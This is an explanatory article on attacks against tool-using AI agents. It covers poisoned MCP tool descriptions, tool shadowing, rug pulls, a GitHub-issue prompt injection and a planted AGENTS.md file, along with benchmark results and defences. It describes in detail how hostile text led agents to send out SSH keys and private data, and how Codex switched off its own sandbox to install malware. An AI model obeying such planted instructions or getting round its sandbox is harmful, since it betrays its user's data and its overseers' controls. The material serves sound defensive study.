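# Tool poisoning compared with prompt injection, plugin trojans and software supply-chain attacks

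## How AI agents use tools, and four ways to attack them

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions, such as reading files or sending email. An agent takes each action through a tool, a program with a written description that the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it. An attacker who writes hostile instructions into the description can turn the agent against its user. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), in which two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs got a popular coding agent to give away private login keys.

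Tool poisoning is related to three older kinds of attack: indirect prompt injection, trojaned plugins and browser extensions, and software supply-chain attacks. Defenders had years of practice against some of these before anyone poisoned a tool description. Whether what they learned also applies to tool poisoning depends on where each attack enters the system, which is easiest to see by following a single tool call.

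### One tool call from start to finish

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Until then, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* put it, every new data source needed its own custom connection. MCP replaced these with one common format, and it spread fast. The US National Security Agency described it as the de facto standard in May 2026, in the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). By that July the project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. (Automated systems presumably account for many of those, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of people.)

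An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. A local server runs on the user's own computer, and a remote one runs on a computer that somebody else operates. The user's application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, connects to one or more servers and passes messages between them and the model.

Suppose the user has connected a weather server and asks whether it is cold in New York. The weather tool here is the example from the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The application sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with an entry for each tool it offers. The weather tool's entry contains a name, `get_weather`; a one-line description, which says that it gets the current weather for a location; and an input schema, which lists the fields for the caller to fill in. This schema has one field, the location,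 with a note that it can be a city name or zip code.

The application then combines the entries from all the servers it has connected to and makes them available to the model, according to Model Context Protocol's design overview. The text of the entries goes into the context, which is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of a dozen widely used kits for building agents and found that they copy descriptions into the context word for word. MCP doesn't limit the length of descriptions or set rules for their content.

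The model has therefore read the descriptions of all the pooled tools, including those it will never use, before it starts work on the user's request. A paragraph from the weather server's author appears next to one from the company that supplies the email tool.

Next the model picks a tool, here `get_weather`, and fills in its input, New York. The application intercepts this output, works out which server the tool belongs to and sends that server a `tools/call` request. Under the specification, a person should be able to refuse the call at this point, but "should" in such documents marks a recommendation that a developer may have reasons to ignore.

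The server's code then runs. The model plays no part in this step and cannot observe it. The code might look up a forecast, and it might do other things too. The Model Context Protocol specification warns developers that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", meaning that a tool can do whatever its author programmed it to do, within the limits imposed by the computer running it.

The application then adds the result, 72°F and partly cloudy, to the context. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool. Long chains of tool calls are common. The NSA gives the example of a travel assistant that takes a prompt of a few words and finds the user's location, the nearest international airport, the visa rules and a set of flights, using a different tool for each.

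### Where each attack enters

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts hostile instructions in a tool's description or other metadata, such as the descriptions of its parameters, and the model reads them along with the legitimate text. In one variant, tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. This works even if the hostile tool never runs, because its description is already in the context. Invariant Labs' original definition of tool poisoning covered only descriptions, while Shaikh and Montaruli also count instructions in a tool's results.

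Indirect prompt injection enters with the returned content. An attacker who has no access to the agent writes instructions into something the agent will read while doing its task, such as a web page or an email, and an honest tool delivers them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. (David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes some of its staff under first names.)

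A trojaned plugin is an add-on to a program, often to a web browser, that does its advertised job but also contains code that acts against its user. An MCP server can be a trojan in the same way. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, local servers are programs that users download and run with the same privileges as the application that connects to them, and an attacker can put malicious code in the server itself. The server's description may contain nothing malicious.

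A supply-chain attack enters before the first request goes out, through software or updates that its victims already trust. The attacker may have tampered with a component deep inside a product, or taken over the account its publisher uses to release new versions.

A package registry is a public catalogue of ready-made software components. npm serves JavaScript programmers, the Python Package Index (PyPI) serves Python programmers, and almost anyone can publish on either. Packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so a developer who installs one may end up running code from dozens of strangers. With automatic updates, users also trust whatever the publisher releases later. A browser, for instance, fetches new versions of its extensions in the background, generally without asking, so an attacker who controls the publisher's account can reach existing users without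 persuading them to install anything.

Developers distribute local MCP servers as packages, through the same channels as other software. Invariant Labs pointed to PyPI when it described the rug pull, a change that makes a tool malicious after the user has approved it.

The usual protection against unwanted change relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. A program can store the hash when a file is approved, compare it with the file's current hash later, and refuse the file if the two don't match. Engineers call this pinning, and Invariant Labs recommended it for tool descriptions as well as packages. Pinning only detects changes made after approval, so a package that was already malicious when it was approved will still pass the check.

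These attacks overlap more than their definitions suggest. Invariant Labs called tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli place the attacker in the supply chain, and both views are defensible.

### The confused deputy

Hostile text has no permissions of its own, so it cannot open a file. It is dangerous because it can reach a program that does have permissions and cause it to misuse them. Computer security researchers called this the confused deputy problem long before language models existed.

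Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file where it would save its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics for the company, so the engineers had given it permission to write to the directory it was stored in, which contained the company's billing records too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to save the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with its notes.

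Norm Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using at a given moment. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy proposed that customers give the compiler a "capability" instead of a bare file name. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have no such token to give.

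David C applies the idea to language models and is more pessimistic about a fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Engineers largely solved a similar-looking problem in databases, SQL injection, by sending commands and user input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Models have no equivalent separation. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit what a confused model can do instead of hoping to prevent the confusion. Based on how models work today, David C judges that prompt injection *may* never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has.

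In MCP's own security documents, "confused deputy" has a narrower meaning. It refers to a flaw in the login process of certain intermediary servers that lets an attacker gain access without the user's proper consent.

### Five questions to ask of every case

Real incidents mix these attacks, and labels alone settle little. Five questions bring out the differences that bear on defence.

1. Who controls the hostile material? Behind a poisoned tool there is a server's author or operator, somebody the user chose to connect to. The attacker in Shaikh and Montaruli's study can rewrite the descriptions and results of a server but cannot alter the user's messages, the model or the code of the agent, and needs only to publish a server that the victim installs. The author of a planted web page needs even less: a place to write that an agent will later read. With extensions and packages there may be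 two parties to keep apart, the publisher whom users trust and an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account.

2. When did the victim come to trust it? Most applications treat installation itself as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions, according to Model Context Protocol (2026) in a post about the labels that servers attach to their tools. One decision then covers everything that comes later. The NSA warns that a server with approval can often change its abilities, or the data it reaches, without a new approval and without the user's knowledge. How quickly depends on where the server runs. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that a remote operator can rewrite a description at any moment, while a local server changes only when the user installs a package update, which leaves a chance to inspect the new version that few people take. With a planted web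 page there was no approval at all. The user trusted the agent to go and read things.

3. Does a model interpret it, or does a computer execute it? Malicious code does what its author wrote, on any machine that meets its conditions. Hostile text works only when a model acts on it, so the same description can succeed with one model and fail with another. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attack met the study's criterion for success. An MCP server contains both kinds of material, and which of them an attacker needs depends again on where the server runs. The code of a remote server cannot open files on the user's laptop, but its description reaches a model that perhaps can. The author of a malicious local server may have no use for a poisoned description, because the code is already on the laptop with the user's privileges.

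4. Whose permissions does it use? Hardy drew a line between the confused deputy and what he called its companion problem, the Trojan horse, which uses the authority that a user hands over by running it. Trojaned plugins and most compromised packages fall on the Trojan-horse side. Hostile text has to borrow the agent's permissions, and these depend on what else the user has connected. A tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, as the MCP project's post on labels points out. The danger comes when the same agent also reads text from strangers and has some way to send data out.

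5. What could the user see? Invariant Labs found that applications typically show people a simplified version of a tool while the model reads the full description. The hidden line in the CV works the same way, visible to the model and invisible to the recruiter. A trojaned plugin goes unnoticed for a different reason, which is that the part the user looks at does its job. MCP's designers recommend that applications show the user what a tool is about to receive before the call goes out, but they concede that the protocol itself cannot enforce such rules, so the answer varies from one application to the next.

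## Poisoned tool descriptions: the 2025 demonstrations and the 2026 measurements

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs published the first demonstration on 1 April 2025. It used a tool that added two numbers. The tool's code was harmless, but its input schema had a field for each number and a third for free text, which addition doesn't need.

The attack was in the description, which contained instructions to read two files on the user's computer before adding any numbers and to copy their contents into the spare field. One was the settings file in which Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, lists the user's MCP servers, often with their passwords. The other was a private SSH key, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. The description also included a reason for the model to comply (the tool would supposedly fail otherwise) and instructions to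 talk about arithmetic without mentioning the files.

Cursor's agent complied. It read both files and passed them to the attacker's server along with the two numbers.

Cursor asks the user to confirm each tool call, so in principle the user could have stopped this one. But the user saw a request to approve an addition, in a dialog box that showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the entire SSH key.

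### Shadowing, and a tool that changed after approval

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. An honest server supplied a tool for sending email, and the attacker's server supplied another addition tool. The addition tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send all email to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead.

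This attack, called tool shadowing, didn't require the addition tool to run. The agent's messages to the user didn't mention the change of address, which appeared only in the input to the email tool. Anyone who checked which tools the agent had used would have found only the trusted one.

Invariant Labs proposed that applications should show people the full tool descriptions and make clear which text the model reads, pin servers and tools to the approved version, and put stricter limits on what can flow from one server to another. The company recommended its own software for the third remedy.

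Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull. The user had connected an agent to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server whose only tool provided a fact of the day. The description of that tool was harmless when the user approved it. The next time the second server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier conversations. Cursor gave no notice of the change, and the agent sent the attacker the chat history in its context.

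WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop the attack, because it protects messages on their way between phones, and the agent had already read them and then sent them out through WhatsApp itself. Invariant Labs pointed out that running the attacker's server in an isolated environment wouldn't have helped either, because the server's code never touched the messages.

This time the dialog box showed the input, but only part of it was visible without scrolling. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people who rely on their contact list would recognise as wrong. The visible part of the message was a short greeting. The stolen conversations were on the same line, far past the right edge of the box, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have shown there was more text.

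In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison asked developers to stop hiding scrollbars, show users the tool descriptions and warn them when a description changes. He thought these measures could at least prevent rug pulls. He was less optimistic about the other attacks, because the underlying weakness isn't specific to MCP. He noted that the WhatsApp server could be dangerous even with no malicious server installed, if somebody sent the user a malicious message.

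Invariant Labs added an experiment of that kind to its post on the same day. The agent read a stranger's message through the legitimate WhatsApp tool and, as the message instructed, gave away the user's contacts. The text that had worked in a tool description failed as a message, so the researchers had to adapt it. They found this route slightly harder overall. One of their guesses was that developers train models to treat a tool's results as less authoritative than its description.

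Other researchers soon described the same problem. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) called it "line jumping" because a server can influence the model before anyone calls one of its tools.

A delayed change of description has since appeared outside the laboratory. In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported an active campaign to spread a malicious MCP server through GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. The server offers to format and summarise text and looks harmless at first. After the connected application has made three tool calls, the server switches to metadata that directs the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud service passwords and the user's command history.

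### The first large benchmark

Invariant Labs had shown that the attack could work, mostly on one application, but gave no success rate. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark to measure one. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total and wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models, checking each by hand. Each test case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned description into the model's context alongside the legitimate ones, gave the model the request, and recorded its tool calls.

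They tested 20 agents this way, based on 16 models, four of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, with an attack success rate of 72.8%. The average was 36.5%, and the lowest rate was 5.1%. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the hostile instruction and carried on with the user's request, so these failures were due to luck as much as to defence.

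The most successful attacks resembled the email demonstration. They changed one input of a call the user wanted anyway, and worked 46.7% of the time. Attacks that tried to make the model call a different tool, for a purpose the user had never mentioned, succeeded less often, at 36.7% and 26.7% for two versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is hard to notice because the user asked for the call.

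Wang and colleagues also took instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and moved them from tool results into tool descriptions. On one small model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, the success rate was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for their own poisoned descriptions. They attribute the difference to timing. A tool's result reaches the model in the middle of a task, as the newest text in the context. The model reads a description earlier, as one of many, and a bare command there has no connection with whatever the user asks for later.

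Invariant Labs had trouble moving its attack text in the opposite direction, from a tool description to a message. Tool poisoning and indirect prompt injection exploit the same weakness in models, but wording that works for one apparently often fails for the other. A team that has tested its agent only against hostile web pages and emails therefore knows rather little about how the agent will handle hostile tool descriptions.

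Wang and colleagues' figure of 72.8% counts intended calls, because their test ended when the model had produced its output. In a real application, the call might then have failed, the application might have blocked it, or the user might have noticed something and refused. But the researchers also scored an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because that wasn't stealthy. These cases made up 18.9% of the failures, and in them the agent still did something its user would not want.

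### Checking what the agent did

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) executed the models' tool calls in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that they could reset after each test. They planted files in the sandbox and, after each run, looked for traces of the attack, such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. They tested eight models on 32 poisoned tools, five times each, all through a coding assistant called Cline.

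Success rates were much higher than in MCPTox despite the stricter criterion, ranging from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's own task in more than 90% of cases on average, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3% in MCPTox and 89.3% here. The gap presumably comes from the test cases and the software around the model, since a stricter criterion would lower the rate. Success rates depend on the hostile texts and the set-up, so comparing them across studies is close to meaningless.

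Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time when they added a new poisoned tool to the agent's environment, and 95.2% of the time when they altered the description of an existing tool. The researchers attribute the difference to trust in familiar tools, but it might also be because the hostile texts for existing tools were better disguised. Some agents identified their harmful actions and tried to reverse them, for instance by restoring a file they had deleted. Such repairs can help with deletions, but they can't undo the leak of a key that has already left the computer.

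A badly chosen criterion can also count attacks that never happened. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own experiments on four small open models and found that their grading program had used the label "poisoned" as an input. The same authorised action could therefore count as normal when the tool description was clean and as compromised when it was poisoned. When they graded on behaviour alone, they reclassified 58 supposed attacks as ordinary completed tasks, which left three confirmed transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. There were also fewer distinct tests than the run count suggested, because 10,200 recorded runs were exact repeats of 180 different requests.

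### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

A low attack success rate might be due to the model or to the software around it. Shaikh and Montaruli designed their study to separate the two. They ran the same 18 models through the same 45 attack scenarios in eleven frameworks, which are kits for building agents, and in the plain OpenAI interface, which served as a baseline with no framework. They had already examined the code of all twelve. They ran the 9,720 combinations from 22 to 24 July 2026.

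In each run, the researchers connected the agent to two servers. The benign server had tools for handling files and for fetching and sending web data, and the malicious server had the poisoned tools. The researchers left a fake secret in a folder that the agent could read and set up a small web server to act as the attacker's website and log every visit. Then they gave the agent a harmless request and monitored its tool calls and the web server's log.

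Some combinations crashed or couldn't run, which left 9,215 with a verdict. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of these, or 22.9%. A second complete run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first, and 93.5% of combinations had the same outcome in both runs, so chance had little effect on the totals.

The 22.9% rate covers more than tool poisoning in the narrow sense. In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the hostile text was in a tool's main description, and the rate for those was 27.2%. In others, it was in the descriptions of input fields or the labels attached to a tool, which are also metadata. In some, it was in a tool's results, which is indirect prompt injection. Instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts.

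### Why so few successes were confirmed thefts

Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the 2,113 successes by strength of evidence:

| Evidence | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's website | 255 | 12.1% |
| The agent contacted the website, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent made a call that served the attacker, but nothing reached the website | 1,371 | 64.9% |

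The size of the bottom group mostly reflects how the researchers built the test. In 1,067 of its cases, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools were dummies that only recorded the call and sent back a stock reply, so no visit to the address could follow. In a real attack, the attacker would own the tool and receive whatever the agent put into the call. In another 290 cases, the agent opened a bait file the researchers had planted, which involves no network traffic. In the last 14, the agent called tools that the scenario had prohibited.

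So the 12.1% probably understates how many of these successes would have hurt a real user. The rate of confirmed theft of the secret was 2.8% (255 of 9,215 runs), not 22.9%.

Shaikh and Montaruli say that earlier benchmarks all measured only whether the model complied, and they present checking for real effects as their main advance. This is unfair to Liu and colleagues, who inspected the sandbox after every run. The comparison of frameworks is the newer contribution.

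### The framework made little difference

Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. These included the plain OpenAI interface, which uses no framework. Its rate was 25.3%, close to the others, which suggests that the frameworks gave no real protection. The remaining three set-ups fell outside this range because of side effects of how they work.

Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. It refuses to start if two servers offer tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. The researchers scored 250 such runs as resistant, although the model never saw the poisoned text. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the other frameworks' rates, though the comparison is rough because those rates still include all 45 scenarios.

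AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and none of its runs reached the attacker's website. The models in AG2 still produced the hostile calls, but the component that carries out calls rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security because of this result.

The smolagents framework was at the other end, with 34.4%. It shows tools to the model as Python code and has the model write code to use them, whereas most frameworks have it fill in a structured form. The researchers think models have learned to resist hostile text in the usual format but resist it less when it appears in code.

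In five of the frameworks, including LangChain, the most widely used, a name clash made the connecting software fail or drop one of the tools. The researchers avoided this by merging the two tool lists themselves and keeping the malicious version. A developer who connected both servers in the ordinary way might have got an error message instead of an attack, so the rates for these five could be somewhat too high.

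The choice of framework can still matter for individual models. Across the nine set-ups with similar averages, the success rate varied by about 10 percentage points for the typical model and by 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. These differences largely cancel out when all the models are pooled.

Finished applications need separate tests because they add their own dialog boxes, permissions and instructions. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. One tool was nearly a copy of Invariant Labs' addition tool. The other three were meant to log the user's activity, create a misleading link, and download and run a script. Cursor failed all four tests. The other six applications each failed at most one outright, but none passed all four without reservation.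 Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions at all, and Claude Desktop and Cline still required users to scroll sideways to see everything in a tool call.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their evidence for this is thin. Most of the applications ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor ran on its default selection of models, so its poor results could be due to the model, the application or both. Huang and colleagues also attribute several of the passes to the model's refusals. The applications did provide some of the protection, occasionally by accident. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the misleading-link test because they run in a text terminal and can't display a link that hides its destination.

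### The model made a large one

Shaikh and Montaruli found that the attack's success rate varied far more among models than among frameworks. The attack succeeded in 49.7% of runs with Amazon's Nova Pro and in 0.4% (two of 465) with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Attack success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
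| 12% to 15% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) |
| 21% to 30% | Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%), Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%) |
| 34% to 50% | Ministral 3 14B (34.3%), GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%), Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

The 2026 results don't support a general rule that more capable models are easier to attack. Wang and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that they often were, because they follow instructions better. Switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, in one case from 14.0% to 41.8%. But in the 2026 results, Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, whereas Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort a company puts into safety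 training explains most of this, which is plausible, though they couldn't measure that effort.

The strongest models also resisted differently from the models of 2025, which had mostly just overlooked the instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten runs that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it told the user that it had found a prompt injection and then made the hostile call anyway.

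Some of the low scores may overstate how safe the models are. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, against 70.9% in MCPTox and 90.0% in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model completed its tasks when nothing was poisoned, and a model that uses tools poorly will look safe because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions either. That might explain DeepSeek-R1's result, though a difference in versions or settings could also be the reason.

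The best scores may overstate how well those models resist poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published attacks, and Invariant Labs' examples had been online for more than a year by July 2026. As they acknowledge, a model may have done well partly because its training data included similar attacks. They also used the same text against every model. An attacker who devised a new kind of attack, or kept rewriting a description until a given model obeyed it, could succeed more often than the table suggests. According to their review of earlier work, MCP-ITP, a system by Li and colleagues that generates poisoned descriptions automatically, reached a success rate of 84.2%. Each of Shaikh and Montaruli's own tests consisted of a single user request, so the results reveal little about long conversations, in which hostile text has more time to take effect.

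### Scanning descriptions before use

None of the twelve set-ups checked descriptions for hostile instructions, and the vendors that Shaikh and Montaruli alerted rejected their reports. The researchers therefore wrote a simple scanner to test how well such a check would work. It runs when a tool is first registered, before the model reads anything, and flags a description if it contains wording typical of instructions, is partly in code, or is longer than 500 characters.

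The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. The test for instruction-like wording caught all 20, and the other two tests caught no others. Some of the 25 scenarios that got through had their hostile text outside the description, where the scanner didn't check. In others, the description was hostile but its wording didn't match the scanner's patterns.

Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the scanner on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, and it flagged nine of them (7.2%). In six of the nine, the most suspicious content was a mention of another tool, such as advice to use that one instead. False positives like these will be hard to eliminate because honest descriptions also instruct the model, telling it when to use a tool and what to do first.

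Nearly all tools are presumably harmless, so with a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, most alarms would be false. If one tool in a hundred were malicious, a scanner with these rates would raise roughly 16 false alarms for every malicious tool it caught, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading the alerts. Shaikh and Montaruli regard scanning as a partial control and would combine it with pinning and with checks on what tools return.

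Filters that use a language model may not do much better. Liu and colleagues put filters based on LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, in front of two of their agents. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% on GPT-4o. It rose from 98.0% to 99.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could easily be chance in a test of 160 runs. Their explanation is that such filters are meant to detect openly malicious text, but a poisoned description reads like an ordinary operating requirement of the tool.

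## Hostile text read through honest tools: a GitHub issue and a planted instruction file

Indirect prompt injection, unlike tool poisoning, works through honest tools. Most people working on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing until Greshake and colleagues (2023) named the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that models in real products also took in text from elsewhere and could call outside services, so a stranger who wrote some of that text could affect a user remotely. They classified the possible attacks and demonstrated several on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

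Their paper appeared in February 2023, 21 months before MCP, and models had few tools to misuse at the time. Within months, a web page could make ChatGPT misuse its plugins, and by 2025 many programmers had given agents access to all their work.

### An issue that anyone could write

GitHub stores each programming project in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can report a problem with a public project by writing an issue, or propose a change by opening a pull request. GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests for its user.

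In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked an agent through this server. They set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. They posted an issue in the public repository that looked like a suggestion to credit the game's author more fully, but contained instructions to collect information from the author's other repositories and publish it.

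The user in the demonstration asked Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's newest model, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the hostile issue, then read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

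The GitHub server's code had no relevant bug, and each tool did what its description said. A scanner looking for poisoned descriptions would have found none, and pinning would have detected no change. The attacker never had permission to read the private repositories, but the agent did, because the server works through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explained. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with a GitHub issue in place of a file name.

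Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Here, a single server from a reputable company supplied all three.

The demonstration used Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user who read the pull request before approving it could have noticed the salary. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner observed that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking what the agent does.

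They also wrote that the weakness affects any agent that uses the GitHub server, whatever the model. Any such agent is exposed, since it can read the issue, but whether it obeys depends on the model. They reported one successful attack on one model, with no success rate. The demonstration shows that strong safety training, by the standards of May 2025, wasn't enough to prevent the attack.

### GitHub's response

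DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described the problem as having "no obvious fix", and Invariant Labs said that GitHub could not solve it alone by changing the server. The company recommended continuous monitoring and giving agents access only to the repositories they need. One of its suggested rules limits an agent to a single repository per session. In the demonstration, the agent would have used up its allowance on the public repository, and software outside the model would have blocked its first attempt to open a private one, even though the model had already accepted the hostile instructions. The drawback is that some honest tasks involve two repositories. (Invariant Labs also made the software that enforces the rule.)

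GitHub doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Invariant Labs, but in August 2025 it added a check to its server that looks for secrets, such as access keys, in tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). GitHub presented the check as a help against prompt injection and listed issues among the places where hostile instructions might be. The risk is serious because a stolen key can give an attacker access to much more than one repository. The check presumably would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, though, because a salary and a plan to move abroad don't look like access keys.

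### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The GitHub attack leaked data but installed nothing. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes a case from October 2026 that began with an alert that a coding agent on a customer's computer was trying to install an npm package called `function-color`. The package was part of a known malware campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

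The researchers traced the agent's decision to a file called `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder. Programmers put files with this name in their project folders to give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run the project's tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads the file when it starts and follows it. The one in the Downloads folder looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but had an instruction near the end to install the package.

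Nobody knows how the file got there, but a web page is one possible route. Weizman and Samet showed that a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can choose its name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried their demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file with only a notification, while Brave asked first.

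The attack also needs the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which people do to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security reported that about half of its customers run a coding agent there. Its customers are companies, so this doesn't mean that half of all programmers do. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that its report is also an advertisement.

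### How the text became installed software

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file, unaltered, in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The attack went through several stages:

1. The user started Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it a task, which could be anything. Codex obeys an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

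2. Codex read the file and treated the installation as part of preparing for the task.

3. Codex edited its own settings to register a new MCP server, supposedly a set of project tools. Codex starts a local server by running a command from its settings, and in this case the command installed the attacker's package.

4. Codex installed the package. It normally works in a sandbox, which blocked access to the network, so it launched a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval requests switched off.

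Accounts differ on the last stage. David wrote that the file contained an instruction for Codex to switch off these protections, whereas Cornelißen quoted Forever Security as saying that the model had written that option itself. This matters for defence because a filter could look for instructions to leave the sandbox, but it would find none if the agent generated that step itself while trying to complete an installation.

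Markovic reported that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The substitution doesn't weaken the result much, because the question was whether Codex would run a program on the file's instructions. It is less clear how much harm the real package would have done. David noted that the campaign delivers malware to Windows computers, yet the planted file relied on a macOS feature.

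The attacker used MCP only to get a command run, so the new server didn't need a working tool. Tool poisoning usually depends on the user deciding to connect to a server, but here the agent made that decision on a stranger's instructions.

An agent can install unsafe software even when the text it reads contains no hostile instructions. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quoted a report on researchers who examined 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors, looking at `llms.txt` files, which websites provide for language models to read. On 120 of the sites, the file named a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. An attacker could have registered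 the names these companies recommended before the researchers did.

### A different attack on Claude Code

Weizman and Samet then wrote a file of their own for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nobody has found this second file on a customer's computer. It contained instructions for the agent to change the address where it sends requests for the model. The new address belonged to the researchers, but they described it in the file as a company's internal gateway. Each request includes the login token that keeps the user signed in, so whoever receives the requests can take over the account.

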